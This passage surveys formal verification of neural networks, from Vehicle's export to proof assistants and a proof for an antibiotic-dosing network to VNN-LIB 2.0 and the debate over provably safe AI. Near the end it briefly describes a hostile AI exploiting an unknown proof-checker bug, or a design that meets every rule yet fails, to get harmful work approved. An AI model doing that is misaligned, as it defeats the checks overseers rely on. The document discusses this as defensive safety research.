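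The export is harder than it looks because Agda and Rocq distinguish Booleans, which a program can compute, from propositions, which need a proof. The test "x ≤ 0" inside an if-statement has to be a Boolean. A statement about all possible inputs to the network has to be a proposition, because the proof assistant contains neither the network nor the solver, so it cannot compute the answer. Vehicle's users write both in the same way, so the compiler uses its type checker to work out which is which.

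### What the solver's verdict counts as

Suppose Marabou reports that the network has the property. Each proof assistant records this differently.

| Proof assistant | The network | The solver's verdict | Can consult Vehicle's stored verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | a call to an outside file | a value that Agda accepts after asking Vehicle | yes |
| Rocq | a function with no visible definition | an axiom | yes |
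| Isabelle/HOL | an unspecified function | an assumption in a "locale" | no |
| Imandra | a function with no visible definition | an axiom | no |

When Agda checks the proof, it calls Vehicle to check whether the stored verdict still applies. Vehicle keeps a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change, so Agda can't silently apply an old verdict to a retrained network. An Isabelle locale is a named set of assumptions. Theorems inside it hold for every function that satisfies those assumptions, and the verdict doesn't become an axiom outside the locale.

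None of the four kernels checks that the network has the property. The theorem about the car therefore depends on Marabou and Vehicle's compiler as well as on the proof assistant. The parts of Vehicle that connect to training and verification tools come to about 60,000 lines of Haskell, which is much more code to trust than a kernel. Daggitt and colleagues argue that the risk of a mistranslation is low because Vehicle's language is small. They also hope to import certificates like those in the section on bounds. Isabelle could then check the network's property and replace the locale's assumption with a theorem.

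Vehicle's developers give several reasons for keeping the network outside the proof assistant. Trained networks may have millions of parameters, and earlier attempts to represent them in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra ran into size problems. Proof assistants also have no connection to the software that trains networks. Their libraries differ too. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, for example, so Vehicle exports fractions instead, which is sound only if the network contains no functions such as tanh.

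### A device that doses an antibiotic

The second proof concerns a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The claim is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, no matter how many doses the device gives.

Daggitt and colleagues use a standard model in which a dose D leads, after time t, to the concentration

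C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises until t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. With the paper's example values, kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, it peaks at about 0.32 · D/V when t ≈ 0.25.

The network must keep the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose at or below the limit. The device must also wait between doses for at least as long as a dose takes to peak. The concentration from earlier doses is then already falling when a new dose arrives, and the new dose never adds more than its peak, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose. By induction, the same holds after every later dose.

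The exponentials at the peak are generally irrational, so the specification for Marabou uses rational bounds on them, which Rocq proves correct. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. Vehicle used the specification to train a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and Marabou then verified that the network satisfies it. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a system with continuous dynamics and a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time.

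The proof is still far from showing that the network could safely dose patients in a hospital. The model treats the body as a single volume of blood and gives the network the exact concentration, without the measurement error included in the car example. The solver's result covers only patients aged 18 to 89 with a temperature between 36.5 and 40 degrees. A network that always returns a dose of 0 would also satisfy every condition in the specification, because the concentration would never rise, but the patient would get no antibiotic.

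### The embedding gap

In Daggitt and colleagues' earlier paper, the program converts a reading of r metres into x = (r + 4)/8 before passing it to the car's network, because networks train best on inputs of a standard size. This maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1. The difference between a property stated in terms of the world and one stated in terms of a network's numbers is called the embedding gap.

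In general, a program consists of conventional code s, an embedding e that turns a situation into numbers, a network f, and a function u that turns the network's output back into something meaningful. A full safety proof has three parts.

1. The network f has some property Ξ of its input and output numbers.
2. If a network has Ξ, then together with e and u it has a property Φ, stated in terms of the world.
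3. If a component has Φ, then the whole program is safe.

A solver can handle part 1, and a proof assistant can handle part 3, which is the induction in the car example. Neither is well suited to part 2. Solvers can't reason about arbitrary code in e and u, and using a proof assistant would require someone to write out Ξ by hand, which may involve tens of thousands of inputs.

Vehicle does the conversion automatically. A reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625 and a reading of −3.25 becomes 0.09375. If x₀ and x₁ are the converted readings, 2s′ − s becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4, so with output y the condition on the network is

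2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25.

It is hard to see that this describes a road. If someone did the conversion by hand and forgot the 4, the limits would be −1.25 and 1.25. A solver could still verify a network against those limits, but the car might leave the road.

Sometimes the range of inputs being verified includes values with no meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input coded as 0 or 1. Checking the two values separately is exact, but ten such inputs give 1,024 cases. Most people therefore let the solver consider every number from 0 to 1. A proof then covers more inputs than necessary, and a counterexample may occur at 0.5, which is neither yes nor no.

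In these examples e is at least a formula. For a car with a camera, e includes the lens, the light and the weather. Proving that the car brakes for every pedestrian within 20 metres would require a description of every image the camera could capture of such a scene.

### What a query means

Most solvers read queries in a format called VNN-LIB. In version 2.0 of the format, one of the two queries for the car could look like this, apart from a line with the version number:

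```lisp
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (<= (+ (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1]) Y[0]) 2.75))
```

The assertions describe a violation in which the readings are in the permitted range but the output is too low. The other query describes an output that is too high. The network has the property if no input satisfies either query.

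Version 1.0 never defined its grammar or the meaning of a query, and solvers accepted incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines both the grammar and what a query means: a function that takes the network files and returns the statement "there is an input that makes every assertion true". It also adds a type system that rejects indices outside the declared shape, such as X[2] in the query above, and comparisons between numbers of different types.

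The word `real` in the query lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Normally a query has to use the number types of the network file, such as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the solver has to answer for those. Anyone who writes `real` instead accepts that the answer may be wrong for the program that runs, for the reasons in the section on rounding. Version 1.0 had no way to make this distinction.

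Queries in the new version can also refer to several networks, or to the same one twice. A query needs this to compare two runs, for example to check that an output never falls when a certain input rises.

Roy and colleagues formalised the whole standard in Agda, which rules out internal contradictions and provides a basis for proving solvers correct. But the networks themselves come in a format called ONNX, which has no formal definition of what a file computes. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its documentation for convolution amounts to one sentence and no formula. Roy and colleagues therefore leave what a file computes as a parameter, called a network theory, which specifies the number types, the arithmetic and the function that each file represents. Every other part of a query now has an exact meaning, and the standard won't have to change when ONNX does. Until somebody writes a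 network theory for ONNX, however, a proof that a solver is correct has to assume one. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of ONNX had announced no release date by 2026.

### Tasks without a specification

For the car, dosing device and aircraft networks in earlier sections, engineers understood the task well enough to write down what a safe output is, using a few measured quantities. Networks are most useful where nobody can do this. There is no formula for a photograph of a cat, or for Bollig's dogs in the first section.

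Researchers usually verify robustness instead, because they can define it without defining what a cat is. But a network that outputs "cat" for every photograph is robust around every image, for changes of any size. Like the dose of 0, this example shows that a specification can leave out a system's whole purpose. In practice, researchers make up for this by measuring accuracy on test images, but that is a measurement on examples, not a proof by a solver.

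It is also unclear which inputs a specification should cover. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, and how a classifier labels them doesn't matter. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition. Specifications commonly cover a small region around each training image instead. A new photograph of a cat will almost certainly lie outside all of these regions, so the proof won't apply to it.

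Text is harder still. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, distinguishes "computational" from "semantic" verification. Computational verification checks that an output meets a stated specification, for example that the retrieved documents support 82.3% of an answer by a certain measure. Semantic verification would establish that a diagnosis is correct or a legal brief is sound. That would require a formal description of the world, and Koomullil doesn't attempt it. Even the computational checks take some judgements as given. For example, a language model decides whether a document supports a particular claim, and Lean only checks the calculation that follows.

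### The case against strong hopes

Some researchers hope that proofs can protect people from advanced AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework with a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the model. These three parts match those of the crosswind proof, but the intended applications include machines that synthesise DNA.

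In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dickson (2024) makes a five-part argument that such guarantees are out of reach in the near term.

**Proofs are about symbols.** Engineers used a formal tool to prove that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not prove anything about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof of the code would leave the other 80%. Dickson expects guarantees to cover at most rough approximations of the world, over short periods.

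The worst threats are too complex to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is also hard to model, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

A simulation also needs data on the state of the world at the start, and those data are missing. A map of just one millionth of a human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes.

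Dickson accepts that AI can find proofs but argues that it will help too late. The difficulty is in the models and specifications. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on these, so adding AI workers of the same ability may not solve the problem quickly.

**People can't confirm that a proof describes a particular machine.** A buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser, but not whether the machine on the table has exactly the wiring described in the proof. A user of an online chatbot has no machine to inspect.

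The crosswind and antibiotic proofs show that "short periods" in the first of these arguments is too pessimistic, because a proof by induction can cover an unlimited time as easily as a minute. They don't weaken the point about approximations.

### The replies

In the discussion that followed, Omohundro's main reply was that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. Engineers should design systems they can prove safe, much as they build bridges according to rules whose limits they know. A proof also doesn't require a simulation. For example, the energy of an ideal spring stays constant, which limits the spring's motion forever without anyone calculating its path. The quantity p + v + w limits the car's motion in the same way.

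For DNA, Omohundro had in mind a much simpler guarantee, that the synthesiser would refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved body and that its hardware would erase its own keys if somebody tampered with it. This is a property of a machine rather than of human biology, so the synthesiser would not need to predict whether a sequence is harmful. Whoever signs would have to judge that, but biosafety committees already have to make such judgements. Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposals, since Dalrymple and colleagues wrote about synthesisers that cannot make certain listed pathogens.

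Others objected that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a proven limit on the probability of harm, not certainty. Dickson replied that a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is of little use when people are trying to misuse it. Dickson also doubted that a weak guarantee would be much easier to obtain than a strong one, because it seems to require almost the same model of the world.

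The bridge comparison drew the sharpest criticism. Design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. One participant expected it would be easy to design a bridge that follows every rule and still collapses, and a hostile AI could do the same. Another asked how anyone would specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server. It is possible to prove that software resists attack because the prover can examine that software, but proving that it harms nothing else requires a list of everything it might harm.

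Omohundro also claimed that any safety property that holds has a proof, by Gödel's completeness theorem. But the theorem only covers statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, and a system can be safe without its safety following from the chosen axioms. Take the repeatedly applied networks from an earlier section. If every safe one had a proof, a program could decide whether a network is safe by searching for a proof and a dangerous run at the same time, since it would always find one or the other. But that problem is undecidable, so some safe networks have no proof. The objection matters less for systems that people design with a proof in mind.

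Two talks disagree about what formal verification can do in practice. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, given by a former maintainer of a widely used tool for testing Python programs, objects that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend the time listing threats and thinking about each one directly. The talk adds that networks with billions of parameters are far too large for the tools, which was still true in July 2026, when the largest network in the verification competition had 138 million. *Provably Safe AI* suggests a way around this, in which an automated system studies a trained network, works out its algorithm and writes that as a Python program. In one example, the network adds numbers, and the verifier Dafny proves that the program adds all numbers correctly. The speaker therefore thinks it is reasonable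 to ban AGI without quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. The speaker acknowledges that the example is a toy, and the proof also depends on addition having a specification to check the program against.

### Where the debate stands in 2026

The supporters were right about theorem proving. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. AI has gone well past that level and solved many old problems in 2026. The length of a proof is no longer a good reason to give up on a verified system. AI tools wrote much of the previous section's Rocq proof about rounding.

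Omohundro proposes letting powerful, untrusted AI systems produce designs with proofs, and accepting a design only if a simple checker approves its proof. The plan therefore depends heavily on the checker, because an AI could get a harmful design approved by exploiting a single bug that nobody else has found, like the ones in Lean's kernel and Nanoda described in the first section.

There has been less progress on models and specifications, where Dickson expected problems. The two systems that Daggitt and colleagues verified in 2026 have a handful of variables and equations that fit on a few lines. Critics and supporters agree on the value of verifying ordinary software. Dickson wants more verified code in power plants and water treatment, and *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified programs written by AI. Omohundro wrote that the main aim was infrastructure that can withstand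 attacks by AI, which is a different goal from proving that an AI itself means well.

Koomullil tested a system in which a language model proposed actions on files in a closed test environment, and a program carried out an action only if it met written conditions that Lean could check. This blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the test introduced, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands and a target of 95%. The rest got through because the conditions didn't cover them, and one could tell from the log which conditions needed extending. The system blocked none of the legitimate deletions and similar actions.
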